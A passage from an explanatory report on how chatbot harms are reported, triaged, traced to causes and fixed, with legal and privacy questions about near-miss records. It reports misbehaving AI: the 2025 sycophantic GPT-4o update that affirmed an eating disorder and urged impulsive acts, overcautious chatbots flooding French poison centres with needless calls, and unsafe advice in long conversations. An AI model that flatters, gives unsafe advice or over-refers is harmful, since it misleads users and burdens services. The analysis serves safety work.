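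Far fewer people report the side effects of medicines. *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms* summarises a review by Hazell and Shakir, which collected 43 estimates from 37 studies in 12 countries. The median estimate was that 94% of adverse drug reactions went unreported, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from 82% to 98%. Each report represents about 17 reactions at 94%, between five and six at 82%, and 50 at 98%, so the median is a poor multiplier for any particular medicine.

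Even severe drug reactions often go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin peels away. Of 674 episodes over six years, only 4% were reported to the national monitoring programme. Yet at one Australian centre, reactions were reported for 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions to medicines.

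Bird strikes are easier to recognise than drug reactions. They often leave a carcass on the runway or a mark on the aircraft, and several aviation workers may notice. In 2024, airport staff filed 63% of the reports, pilots 18% and air traffic controllers 10%, according to the FAA. Air traffic staff have to report every bird strike they learn about. A drug reaction can look like part of the patient's illness, and only one doctor may be in a position to connect it with the drug. That doctor may not know how to report it. *Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Ethiopia* (Hailu and Mohammed, 2020), a review of 13 studies, found that about a third of the country's health professionals did not.

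Harm from chatbots is more like a drug reaction than a bird strike. The 5% recording rate assumed for injuries in the invented chain is close to the 6% implied by Hazell and Shakir's median. Even 5% may be too high for chatbots, because a doctor usually knows which medicines a patient takes but not what the patient has asked a chatbot. The rate must be lower still for near misses.

### What a rise in reports means

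The number of reports can rise because people use a product more, because it fails more often, or because they report a larger share of its failures. Dividing the number of reports by the amount of use removes the effect of growth in use. For example, the number of people asking ChatGPT health questions each week rose by about 30% between January and July 2026. If the number of questions per person, the answers, and people's willingness to complain had all stayed the same, complaints would also have risen by about 30%.

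Aviation shows how to separate the other two causes. At American passenger airports, reported wildlife collisions rose from 12.70 per 100,000 take-offs and landings in 2000 to 41.29 in 2024, according to the FAA. More flights cannot explain that increase. But collisions that damaged the aircraft rose only from 1.40 to 1.46, and the average weight of the reported birds fell by 64%. Airports were probably recording many small, harmless collisions that they used to ignore. At smaller airports that mainly serve private aircraft, the rate of damaging collisions rose by 77%, so the danger there may have grown.

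The denominator of a reporting rate has to measure use of the product. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Buabeng, Dsane-Aidoo and colleagues, 2023) notes that reports in Ghana rose from 13 to 126 per million people between 2012 and 2018. Dividing by population doesn't show whether people were taking more medicines. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) uses daily doses instead, comparing voluntary reports per 10,000 doses sold with reactions per 10,000 doses in a study that actively looked for them.

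A chatbot company could make the same comparison. In an invented example, suppose users complain about dangerous dosing advice in two of every million health conversations, but the company finds 200 cases per million when it follows up a random sample. There would be 100 cases for every complaint. If complaints doubled the next year while the follow-up still found 200 cases per million, users would be reporting a larger share of cases, even though cases were no more common.

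Reviewing conversations directly also avoids relying on people's reports. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that the share of high-risk conversations rose with each major version of ChatGPT from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, then fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria. Neither a growing number of conversations nor greater publicity can explain the rise. Longer conversations might explain it, because a single bad reply was enough to make a conversation high-risk. Counting unsafe replies per thousand would help show whether the replies themselves had become worse.

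## How a company can turn a report into a fix

A report of bad advice helps protect people only after the company works out why the answer was wrong, changes the product and checks that the change helped. An invented example can show these steps.

A man has been talking to a chatbot about home repairs for 40 messages when he asks whether he can add a second cleaning product to the one already in his bath. He writes that he's sure it will be fine, and the chatbot tells him to go ahead. The mixture would give off a poisonous gas. His daughter reads the answer over his shoulder, checks the label and stops him. She reports this intercepted near miss from his phone that evening.

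### Intake and matching

The company should first save a copy of the conversation, because the father may delete it. It should also save the model version, the chatbot's standing instructions and its memory of earlier chats. The form should ask the daughter whether her father mixed the products and whether anyone feels ill. If either answer is yes, the form should give her the poison centre's number before asking anything else.

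Someone who knows the chemistry then has to check whether the answer was unsafe, since users can be wrong too. In this case, a toxicologist agrees with the daughter that it was.

Next, staff look for similar reports, matching them by the danger and the chatbot's mistake. They find two from the past month, one about different brands with the same ingredients and one that is just a thumbs-down without a comment. Searching for the exact product names would have missed the first, and grouping all complaints about cleaning would have made all three reports hard to find among those about ruined carpets. Staff also count the people affected, so that a second message from the daughter isn't counted as a new case.

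### Deciding what to fix first

A company with thousands of reports could rank the faults with a simple score:

Score = severity × reach × repeatability

Severity is a score for the worst harm that could plausibly follow, such as 1 point for property damage, 10 for a hospital stay and 100 for a death. Reach is the number of similar questions users ask each week, which the company can estimate from its conversation logs. Repeatability is the share of answers that are unsafe when staff run the saved conversation many times on the current model. The table compares three invented faults, on the assumption that each fault's repeatability is the same for all similar questions.

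| Fault | Reports a month | Severity | Similar questions a week | Unsafe share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves a dangerous mixture of cleaning products | 3 | 100 | 20,000 | 2% | 40,000 |
| Gives stain-removal advice that ruins clothes | 900 | 1 | 500,000 | 5% | 25,000 |
| Gives a wrong dose of a rare medicine | 1 | 100 | 300 | 40% | 12,000 |

A company that ranked faults by the number of reports would start with the ruined clothes. The score puts the cleaning products first, but only because a death counts for 100 points. If a death counted for 10, the cleaning products' score would drop to 4,000 and the clothes would come first. No formula can determine how much ruined clothing is as bad as a death, so a company might deal with all potentially fatal faults before any others, and use the score only to put them in order.

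Estimating the unsafe share precisely also takes many runs. If 2 of the first 100 runs are unsafe, the true rate could be from about 0.2% to 7%, and the score from about 5,000 to 140,000. If 40 of 2,000 runs are unsafe, the range for the true rate narrows to between 1.4% and 2.7%.

### Finding the cause

Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of AI failures into three groups. System factors include the training data and the company's standing instructions. Contextual factors include what the user wrote and what other information the system could get. Cognitive errors, such as misunderstanding a request, usually have causes in the other two groups. The framework is for AI agents, but much of it applies to chatbots.

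The bad answer about cleaning products has at least five possible explanations:

- The model doesn't know that the mixture is dangerous.
- It knows, but failed to ask exactly which products the man meant.
- It agreed with him because he sounded sure.
- Its caution wore off during a long conversation.
- The product's design got in the way, for example through an instruction to keep answers short.

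Staff can test these explanations by changing one thing at a time and running each version 2,000 times. The results below are invented.

| Version of the conversation | Unsafe answers in 2,000 runs |
|---|---|
| As the man wrote it | 40 |
| With the exact product names added | 3 |
| With the question moved to the start of a new chat | 8 |
| Without his remark that he was sure | 37 |
| Without the instruction to keep answers short | 39 |

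The model usually answers correctly when given the product names, so it has the necessary knowledge. Its main mistake was not asking for them, and the long conversation made that mistake more likely. The last two changes made so little difference that chance could easily explain it.

In another case, any of the five explanations could be the right one. Follow-up questions matter for poisons because the danger depends on details such as the exact product and the dose. Craig Smollin, the Californian poison centre doctor, told Lassen News that chatbots often begin with good advice about drugs and medicines but can later give unsafe replies. OpenAI has acknowledged a similar weakness in its safeguards, which work well in short conversations but can become less reliable in long ones, according to THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025).

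A chatbot's standing instructions can also cause failures. Ezell and colleagues recall that in May 2025, a change to the instructions for xAI's chatbot Grok led it to raise a political topic in unrelated conversations. Retraining the model would have been a poor fix, because the model had not changed.

### Repairs and regression tests

The quickest fix is to block the question. Google did something close to this in January 2026, when it removed AI summaries about liver tests after *The Guardian* criticised them. The summaries had given normal ranges that ignored factors such as age, sex and ethnicity. According to Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026), Google removed the summaries only for specific phrases, not for health searches in general.

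*The Guardian* then found that slightly different searches, such as "lft reference range", could still produce a summary. When others tried these variations several hours after the newspaper published its report, no summaries appeared. But Storyboard18's *Google pulls AI Overviews from select medical searches after Guardian investigation* reports that Google still offered to answer the same questions in AI Mode, its conversational search. IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* quotes a Google spokesperson's reply to the newspaper, which said that the company does not comment on individual removals but takes action when summaries lack context or break its policies. An outside report clearly led to a change in this case, but outsiders can't tell whether Google also corrected the underlying fault.

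The company can also make slower, broader repairs by changing the chatbot's standing instructions, training the model on better answers, or redesigning the product. For the cleaning products, staff train the model to ask for their exact names before it approves any mixture.

In May 2026, OpenAI introduced "safety summaries", a more general fix for risks that build up slowly. The summaries let ChatGPT take earlier warning signs into account, including signs from previous conversations. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when the system should create a summary and how long ChatGPT should consider it. OpenAI tested the change on conversations chosen to be difficult, so the results don't show how often it helps in ordinary use.

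After the repair, staff turn the daughter's report into a regression test, a stored test that checks new versions for a known failure. Google's experience suggests the test should include reworded questions. It should also include questions about harmless mixtures, so that a chatbot that refuses everything fails. Staff should keep some questions out of the training data, because a model that has learned the right reply to one conversation may still get another wrong.

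Because a chatbot's answers vary, passing a test once is weak evidence that a fix works. If 3,000 runs produce no unsafe answers, staff can be 95% confident that the rate of unsafe answers to those questions is below 0.1%. If users ask 20,000 such questions a week, even a 0.1% rate would mean 20 unsafe answers a week. The company also has to repeat the test whenever it changes the model, which can be often. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within about a year.

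### The flattering ChatGPT update

The April 2025 update to GPT-4o, mentioned earlier, shows how a fault can get through several kinds of test. It made the model too flattering, a fault known as sycophancy, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company explained what had happened in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and then at greater length in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including attempts to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. During one stage of training, reward signals score a model's answers, and the model becomes more likely to write the kinds of answer that score well. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People sometimes prefer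 to hear that they are right, so the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse.

OpenAI checked the update in several ways before release. The results of its standard behaviour tests generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares the results with those from the old one, people seemed to like the update. Some expert testers who talked with the model reported that it "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

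OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The safety tests that could stop a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users, but also covered important questions about suicide and health. The company mainly tracked other misbehaviour, such as making things up, over time. It therefore had to choose between trusting good measurements and acting on a few testers' unease. It released the update and later called that decision "the wrong call".

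The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained about the flattery, but some replies were more worrying. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report about a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, which ChatGPT supplied. OpenAI itself said the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

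OpenAI spent two days watching how people used the update and what they reported. By Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late that night, staff changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm quickly, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version. The restoration took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new problems.

The first explanation blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The software developer Simon Willison found it "relatively thin", but Willison (2025) compared the second one to a good post-mortem, the kind of report engineers write after a service breaks down. In it, OpenAI promised several changes:

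- Problems with behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could stop a release even if the A/B tests looked good.
- Tests for sycophancy would become part of the release process.
- Hands-on testing would count for more in the final decision.
- Some updates would go first to volunteers who wanted to give feedback.
- OpenAI would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

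Both explanations appeared within days of the withdrawal, so they describe what OpenAI intended to do, not how well it worked. Restoring an earlier version was also an unusually easy repair, possible only because the fault was new. If a chatbot has always given wrong answers about cleaning products, the company has no safe version to restore.

The same conflict between ratings and judgement could arise in the invented case. In an A/B test, many people would probably prefer a chatbot that told them to go ahead over one that asked them to read out two labels. A company that relied on their ratings might reject the fix.

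### Checking both kinds of error after release

After releasing the fix, the company keeps watching the same channels. A fall in reports is weak evidence by itself. The company received only three reports in a month, so a month with none would happen about 5% of the time even if nothing had changed. People may also have stopped reporting because they got no reply. Checking a random sample of new conversations about cleaning products is a better test.

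That check has to cover false alarms as well as missed dangers. Suppose users ask 180,000 questions a week about harmless mixtures, in addition to the 20,000 about dangerous ones. The table compares the old chatbot with two possible repairs, again using invented results.

| Version | Dangerous mixtures approved, out of 20,000 | Harmless mixtures sent to a poison centre, out of 180,000 |
|---|---|---|
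| Old chatbot | 400 | 1,800 |
| Tells everyone to call a poison centre | 0 | 180,000 |
| Asks for the product names first | 10 | 3,600 |

A company that counted only missed dangers would choose the second version. If one in 100 of the people with harmless mixtures followed its advice, poison centres would get 1,800 needless calls a week, compared with 18 before. The third version would cause 36 needless calls a week. It would still approve ten dangerous mixtures. It would also annoy people who didn't have the bottles to hand, and some of them might give up and mix the products anyway. The company would need to look for those people by checking what users wrote after the chatbot asked its question.

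Having a chatbot tell more users to call an expert is an attractive fix for a company because someone else has to handle the calls. French poison centres have faced a surge in calls since July 2026, many from people whom AI had told to ring about harmless things. Nobody outside the companies knows whether this advice began as a response to earlier missed dangers, but the centres get the extra calls either way. Antipov distinguishes such advice from an invented medical fact. Advice to call an expert looks safe to the developer, but it can disrupt a health service when millions of people receive it.

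In Paris, pharmacy and medical students came in to help, but the shifts were still exhausting and two doctors had already given up, according to Noovo Info. In Marseille, some staff were thinking of leaving. On 14 October, the French association of poison centres asked the health ministry for another 2 million euros a year, which would mean taxpayers paying for the extra work created by the chatbots' caution. The ministry replied that it was studying solutions.

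The centres could try to answer more simple questions themselves. The Belgian centre, which also hears from many people about non-toxic products and doses, launched a website partly to keep its telephone line free for emergencies. Centre Antipoisons considers it essential to reassure such callers so that they don't burden family doctors and hospitals. Katharina von Fabeck, who directs the Marseille centre, said it was too early to know whether the Belgian website had worked. The website could help only if the AI sent people there or they looked there before ringing.

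The more direct remedy is for AI companies to change the answers. A doctor wrote to Google, Mistral AI and the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude to ask them to improve their tools' answers, but had received no reply by 26 November 2026. On 3 December, *À cause de l'IA, les centres antipoison sont saturés* (Jonniaux, 2026) still described the poison centres as overwhelmed. A company could have started on a fix without replying, but the centres couldn't know whether to wait for one or plan for more calls.

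The appeal may also have been hard for the companies to process. Their reporting forms are mostly designed for complaints about a single answer, but a poison centre hears from thousands of callers and doesn't have their chatbot conversations. Still, company staff could test some of the examples in minutes, for instance by asking the chatbot whether it is safe to eat a salad after removing a slug. The centres could help by sending weekly counts of common needless questions, in the callers' own words, along with a list of real poisonings that a less cautious chatbot must not miss. A company could turn both lists into regression tests.

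### How reports can mislead

Ranking problems by the number of complaints can hide dangerous faults that few people report. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, thousands of people who missed it as a companion posted about their grief. OpenAI had reason to take their distress seriously, but a ranking by number of posts would have put it far above a wrong dose for a rare medicine. Users can also organise a campaign against a safeguard that annoys them, while the people it protects don't know that they need it. Counting people instead of messages helps a little, but comparing complaints with a random sample of conversations helps more, because the sample includes people who never complain.

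Staff may fail to reproduce a real failure because it is rare. If the chatbot approved the dangerous mixture only once in 10,000 times, 1,000 runs would show no unsafe answer about 90% of the time. Staff might then close the report as a mistake or a hoax, even though 20,000 questions a week would produce about two unsafe answers. They would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the failure.

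A company can do that many runs for a potentially fatal fault but not for every complaint. When staff can't reproduce a failure, they can try the model version that gave the original answer, if they still have it, and look for other conversations with the same features. They should also keep the saved conversation, since a second report months later could make the first one believable.

Targets for the number of reports or the speed of closing them can also corrupt the process, because neither measures how safe the chatbot's answers are. If managers reward a team for receiving fewer reports, the team can succeed most easily by making reporting harder, for example by moving the button into a menu, adding compulsory questions or no longer replying to users. If managers reward quick closure, staff have a reason to dismiss reports that need 30,000 runs to check.

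The better targets are the rates of missed dangers and false alarms in random samples that another team has checked. With those rates, the company could also tell whether reports fell because answers became safer or because fewer people reported problems.

### What companies publish about their repairs

OpenAI has published the general steps it follows to improve ChatGPT's answers about mental health. It defines the possible harms, measures them with tests and data from real conversations, has outside experts review its definitions, and then changes the model or the product. The fifth step, according to Digital Watch's *New ChatGPT model reduces unsafe replies by up to 80%*, is to keep repeating the process. OpenAI released the update covered in that article on 3 October 2025, after working with more than 170 mental health experts, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).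 These steps start from a type of harm, so they don't show what happens to an individual user's report.

OpenAI publishes individual incidents involving its agents. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* put the total at 19 cases by 16 October 2026. It is unclear whether any company regularly does the same for the advice its chatbots give consumers. OpenAI's explanation of the sycophantic update gives much of the necessary detail, but it concerns a fault that millions of people could see. A wrong answer about cleaning products would not attract that attention if one user's daughter caught it in time.

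News reports are a poor way to learn whether a company fixed a problem. Popchanovska and colleagues used a language model to classify media-reported responses to 6,893 AI incidents into categories ranging from corrections and restrictions to avoidance and denial. They argue that denial can prolong harm by delaying information that regulators, courts and the public need. But they counted a promise to improve a chatbot as a response whether or not the company kept it, and they did not check whether any response worked.

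A one-page entry about the cleaning products could give the date of the report, the affected versions, the cause, the repair, and the rates of missed dangers and false alarms before and after the repair. The company could leave out the family's details and the product names, and share the exact test privately with other chatbot companies whose models might make the same mistake.

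## Liability, privacy and confidential reporting

A record of near misses can help a chatbot company prevent injuries, but if somebody is injured anyway, the victim's lawyers can use it to show that the company knew about the danger. In American lawsuits, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, a process called discovery. Suppose a company has logged three near misses in which its chatbot approved a poisonous mixture of cleaning products, and then another user dies from such a mixture. The log would help the family argue that the death was foreseeable and that the company was negligent.

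An invented example shows how this can discourage record keeping. A company that keeps no record of near misses pays for ten injuries a year, at $1 million each. With a record, it could fix enough faults to prevent six of them, but the other four would cost $3 million each because the victims could prove what the company had known. Keeping the record would therefore prevent six injuries a year but raise the company's annual costs by $2 million.

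Wei and Heim cite research in which fear of liability was among the most common reasons people and companies gave for not reporting incidents. They also warn that companies expecting lawsuits may deliberately keep fewer documents.

Under Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, plaintiffs generally can't use a safety measure that a company took after an injury to prove that the company was negligent. A company can therefore fix its chatbot after a death without the fix counting as an admission. But the rule doesn't cover a list of near misses from before the death, and many courts don't extend it to the internal investigation that led to the fix.

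### Lawsuits and inquiries against OpenAI

In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' allegation that OpenAI's software had flagged her ChatGPT account about eight months earlier for "gun violence activity and attack planning". The plaintiffs also allege that an internal safety team recommended telling the police, that company leaders overruled the team and deactivated the account, and that she then opened another.

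OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said it was "completely untrue" that the people making these decisions do not prioritise safety. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised for the failure to alert the police. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* that the company has also asked the court to dismiss the suits, arguing that they belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are.

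The flag concerned what a user might do to other people, so it differs from a record of bad advice, but it creates a similar legal problem. If OpenAI had never searched for violent conversations, it would have had no flag and no rejected recommendation to explain. Searching less may not protect a company, though a cautious lawyer might recommend it. The plaintiffs mainly accuse OpenAI of failing to act on what it found, and victims could also sue a company for failing to look.

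OpenAI tried to keep the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations sealed. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that on 3 December a federal judge in California refused a blanket seal and ordered their release on 8 December, except for the parts about weapons and explosives. OpenAI had cited the Stored Communications Act, which restricts the disclosure of users' electronic communications. The judge found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applied to ChatGPT, so another company could still make a better argument. British Columbia's attorney general had said that OpenAI refused to give the province the chat history (Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*), so information that the government requested without success may come out through the lawsuits.

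Regulators also want internal records. In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations. It is seeking documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). A subpoena is not a finding that either company broke the law, and OpenAI said it would "engage constructively" (Stanciuc (2026), *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*). The same week, eight state attorneys general brought separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI (Bernard and Hendrix (2026), *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). A company deciding whether to start a file of near misses now has to assume that a regulator may ask for it.

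Companies cannot safely avoid liability by deleting records. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that The New York Times and other news organisations asked a judge to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting ChatGPT conversation logs they wanted as evidence. That dispute is about copyright, but a court could punish a company for deleting safety records once it had reason to expect a lawsuit.

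### How pilots report their mistakes

American aviation deals with this conflict by sending reports to an organisation that can't punish anyone. Since 1976, the space agency NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) for the FAA, the aviation regulator. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics can report near misses to it. According to NASA, the system has received more than 2.3 million reports and now generally gets over 10,000 a month.

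Suppose a pilot lines up to land on the wrong runway, notices in time and climbs away. She sends NASA a report, with her name and contact details on a separate identification strip. NASA's analysts read the report and return the strip to her. They also delete anything that might identify her or the other people she mentions, according to an earlier version of the FAA's guidance. NASA then shares the anonymous report with the aviation industry, and it no longer has any names it could give to a court.

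The pilot also gets some protection from punishment. The FAA may not use her report, or anything it learns from it, in an enforcement action (FAA, 2021). If it hears about the mistake from another source, such as a controller, it can still investigate, but she may avoid a penalty because she filed a report. NASA lists several conditions for waiving the penalty, including that the violation was accidental and that the FAA has not found her guilty of another in the past five years.

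The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) keeps reports of near misses confidential, but not reports of accidents or crimes. If somebody reports an accident or crime, NASA forwards the report to the authorities with the reporter's name attached, and the ordinary investigators investigate the incident. The FAA says NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality.

The comparison with chatbots is imperfect. The waiver gives pilots a reason to report because they could lose their licences, but a chatbot user who nearly mixed two dangerous cleaning products has broken no rule and would gain nothing from a waiver. It would mean more to a company or its engineers. Hiding which company a report was about would also be hard, because there are only a few large chatbots and an engineer can't fix a fault without knowing the product and version.

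A person who survived a dangerous combination of illegal drugs after a chatbot reassured him would have to admit a crime to report it. If a reporting system for AI copied aviation's exception for crimes too literally, it would drive away people whose reports could prevent deaths.

### Why few railways joined

The Federal Railroad Administration tried to copy the aviation system with its Confidential Close Call Reporting System. As in aviation, NASA receives the reports, under an agreement with the railway regulator described in a federal filing on omb.report. But the railway system operates through agreements between the regulator and individual companies. Wei and Heim cite a 2022 government report that only 23 of about 800 companies had joined. Some later withdrew because they thought the system was ineffective.

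This is less than 3% of companies, though it may be a larger share of railway workers if the companies that joined were big. The failure still shows that a trusted, neutral recipient isn't enough. A pilot can report to ASRS even if her airline objects, whereas a railway worker can report only if the employer has signed up.

A voluntary reporting system for AI could have the same problem. A few companies provide most of the chatbots people use, so one company's refusal to take part could leave out a large share of near misses. Wei and Heim doubt that aviation is the right model, partly because AI developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details. Some of the FAA's other reporting programmes also rely on labour unions, which hardly exist in the AI industry.

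### Hospital reports that stay out of court

American hospitals have stronger legal protection for their reports. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a hospital can send reports of errors and near misses to a patient safety organisation, an outside body listed by the federal health department. The organisation analyses reports from many hospitals and advises them on how to prevent similar errors. Plaintiffs generally can't obtain the reports through discovery or use them as evidence.

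The protection covers what the hospital prepares for the patient safety organisation, but not the original facts. If a nurse gives a patient the wrong drug, the patient's lawyer can still get the medical chart and question the nurse. Courts have disagreed over whether the protection covers some records that state law also requires hospitals to keep.

Protection of this kind may encourage reporting. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to submit incident reports if the reports were protected from discovery. But people don't always do what they say in surveys, and a doctor's fear of a lawsuit may differ from a technology company's.

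The law could already cover reports of some near misses with chatbots. Suppose a hospital pharmacist stops a patient from combining two medicines on a chatbot's advice. If she enters the incident in the hospital's safety system, and the hospital sends her report to a patient safety organisation, the law should cover the report. The conversation on the patient's phone would still be available as evidence.

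OpenAI could not easily get the same protection for its own analysis of the conversation. The Act protects reports from health care providers, meaning people and organisations that state law licenses or authorises to provide care. A company whose terms say that its chatbot is not for diagnosis or treatment would have trouble claiming to be a provider. Congress would probably have to amend the Act or pass a similar law for AI.

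Legal protection can also stop a report from reaching the people who could fix the fault. A patient safety organisation may disclose protected reports only for certain purposes. One is to inform the FDA and manufacturers about products the FDA regulates, but these have not included general-purpose chatbots. The organisation could send the chatbot company a version that identified no patient, hospital or reporter. The hospital could also report the facts to the company separately, with the patient's permission, but that report would not have the same protection.

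### Proposals for AI

Shrishak proposed in 2023 that AI developers and the organisations that use their systems should report near misses voluntarily and confidentially. They would not be punished for the near misses and would have incentives to report them. Judging by the railway system, these incentives seem to matter more than the reporting form or who receives the reports.

In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues recommend starting with compulsory reports of a few narrowly defined, severe events, while people and companies report lesser harms voluntarily. They argue that a broad or vague duty could discourage companies from taking part or overwhelm the regulator with poor reports. A duty to report every wrong medical answer from a chatbot would surely overwhelm the regulator in this way.

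In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) propose adding a way for the public to report incidents and an independent agency to investigate the causes of major ones. They found that voluntary reporting in American health care had missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare, so they want a common minimum standard for what each report contains.

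Wei and Heim explain why one system rarely serves both learning and accountability. An organisation needs people to admit mistakes early in order to learn from them, including mistakes nobody else has noticed, but a regulator needs the power to punish a company in order to hold it responsible. Few companies would volunteer a near miss to an agency that could fine them for it. Wei and Heim suggest that policymakers who want both learning and accountability may need separate systems, such as an aviation-style one for learning and another in which complaints from the public can lead to an audit.

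The daughter who stopped her father from mixing two cleaning products could report the near miss to the learning system. Its staff would remove the family's details and send a description of the fault to the chatbot company, which could explain the cause and the repair without creating evidence against itself. If another user later died from the same mixture, the company would have to report the death to a regulator. A form such as FLARE-AI could send near-miss reports to the learning system and reports of deaths to the regulator.

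Some evidence supports the compulsory half of this arrangement. Wei and Heim cite a study by Kesari, who found that when states required companies to report data breaches to the attorney general, identity theft complaints from consumers fell by an average of 10.1%. Some states had exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when thieves had also stolen the key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. An AI law that exempted "near misses" without defining them might tempt companies to describe injuries as near misses.

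### What confidentiality costs the people who are harmed

Confidentiality can protect a company from claims by the people it has injured. In the invented example at the start of this section, keeping the near-miss record out of court would reduce the company's costs from $12 million to $4 million. The company would gain by maintaining the record, and the six people would still be spared injury. But the four who were injured would receive $8 million less between them, because they could no longer prove what the company had known.

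Secrecy could also make the company slower to fix its faults, because it could file a near-miss report that nobody outside will ever see and do nothing. The company has a strong reason to repair every fault it records if its reports can appear in court. Manufacturers of other products have used confidential settlements and broad court orders to keep defects from the public, according to research that Wei and Heim cite.

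Supporters of confidential reporting can reply that companies would still have to report deaths and serious injuries, as is the case for accidents in aviation. Victims could still sue and obtain the conversation, the model's test results and the engineers' emails. They would lose access only to the company's confidential report, and this would be no loss if the company would never have written it without protection.

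This reply is persuasive only if the compulsory system exists. Most current reporting duties for AI start at harms far larger than a single poisoning, so in the United States a confidential system introduced on its own would give companies legal protection without a matching duty to report. The reply also assumes that the protection stays narrow, since a company that labelled all its safety work as near-miss reporting could hide the emails that victims were supposed to get.

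A law could protect reports only if companies act on them. For example, a report might lose its protection if the company had not investigated the fault within 90 days, or had falsely told the learning system that the fault was fixed. Companies would then be less certain about what would stay confidential, and some might report less. That seems a reasonable trade-off for potentially fatal faults, though nobody has tested such a rule on AI companies.

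### Reading users' conversations

Confidential reporting protects the people and companies that send reports. Users also need protection, because a search for near misses may expose what they have written about their illnesses, drug use or suicidal thoughts. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action in which two ChatGPT users allege that workers at outside companies read millions of conversations without users' consent. Plaintiffs have also gone to court over OpenAI allegedly deleting conversations and failing to act on what they contained.

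Asking for consent in a separate question, with a real option to refuse, would be fairer than including it in the terms of service. Few people read those terms, and somebody in a crisis is unlikely to stop and think about them. But a separate question could skew the results, because people who agree may differ from those who refuse. Conversations also often mention relatives and friends, who have not given consent.

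People may stop asking for help if they think someone is watching. In an invented example, 1,000 people a week ask a chatbot about combining drugs, and 50 get an unsafe answer. The company announces that staff may read such conversations, and 300 people stop asking. If the chatbot is no safer, the remaining 700 will get about 35 unsafe answers, and the company may mistake the drop from 50 for progress. Some of the 300 may ask a poison centre instead, which would be an improvement, but others may ask nobody. It is unclear how strongly monitoring deters chatbot users.

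Users will be more afraid of having their conversations read if that can lead to a visit from the police. *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice* (Kitson, 2026) describes the conflict between reporting threats of violence and keeping users' conversations confidential. A company has to be able to identify users when it looks for threats, but usually not when it looks for bad medical answers, because the fault is in the chatbot. It could therefore run the two searches separately, remove names before anyone looks for near misses, and tell users plainly which kinds of threat it would report.

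### Linking conversations with health records

A conversation log rarely shows whether the user came to harm, but a hospital record may. Linking the two is the most direct way to tell near misses from harm events. It is also the most intrusive, because either the chatbot company would learn which of its users went to hospital, or the hospital would learn what its patients had asked in private.

An intermediary could link the records without either of them learning this. The chatbot company and the hospitals would turn each person's email address or telephone number into a code, using a secret key that the intermediary doesn't have. The company would label each code according to whether the user had received a safe or an unsafe answer, and the hospitals would send codes for the patients they had admitted. The intermediary would match the codes and release only the totals, which might look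 like these invented ones:

| Answer to a question about chest pain | Users | Admitted within a week |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2,000 | 40 |
| Safe | 20,000 | 200 |

If the two groups were otherwise alike, the unsafe answers would account for about 20 of the 40 admissions, because 1% of the users who got a safe answer were admitted too. Most of the near misses would be among the 1,960 people who got an unsafe answer and were not admitted, but that group could include people who died at home or went to a hospital outside the scheme.

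Requiring consent would protect people better but make the results less certain. If only 5% of users agreed, the first row would shrink to 100 people with two expected admissions, and the actual number could easily be zero or four by chance. Health data has special legal protection in the European Union, so researchers would need explicit consent or another legal ground, such as certain kinds of public health research. In the United States, the main health privacy law covers hospitals and insurers but generally not consumer chatbot companies, so the hospital records would usually be subject to stricter rules than the chat records.

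### What can leave the company or clinic

Researchers and regulators don't always need the conversations themselves. The table compares several alternatives that a chatbot company or clinic could release, along with conversations that users donate.

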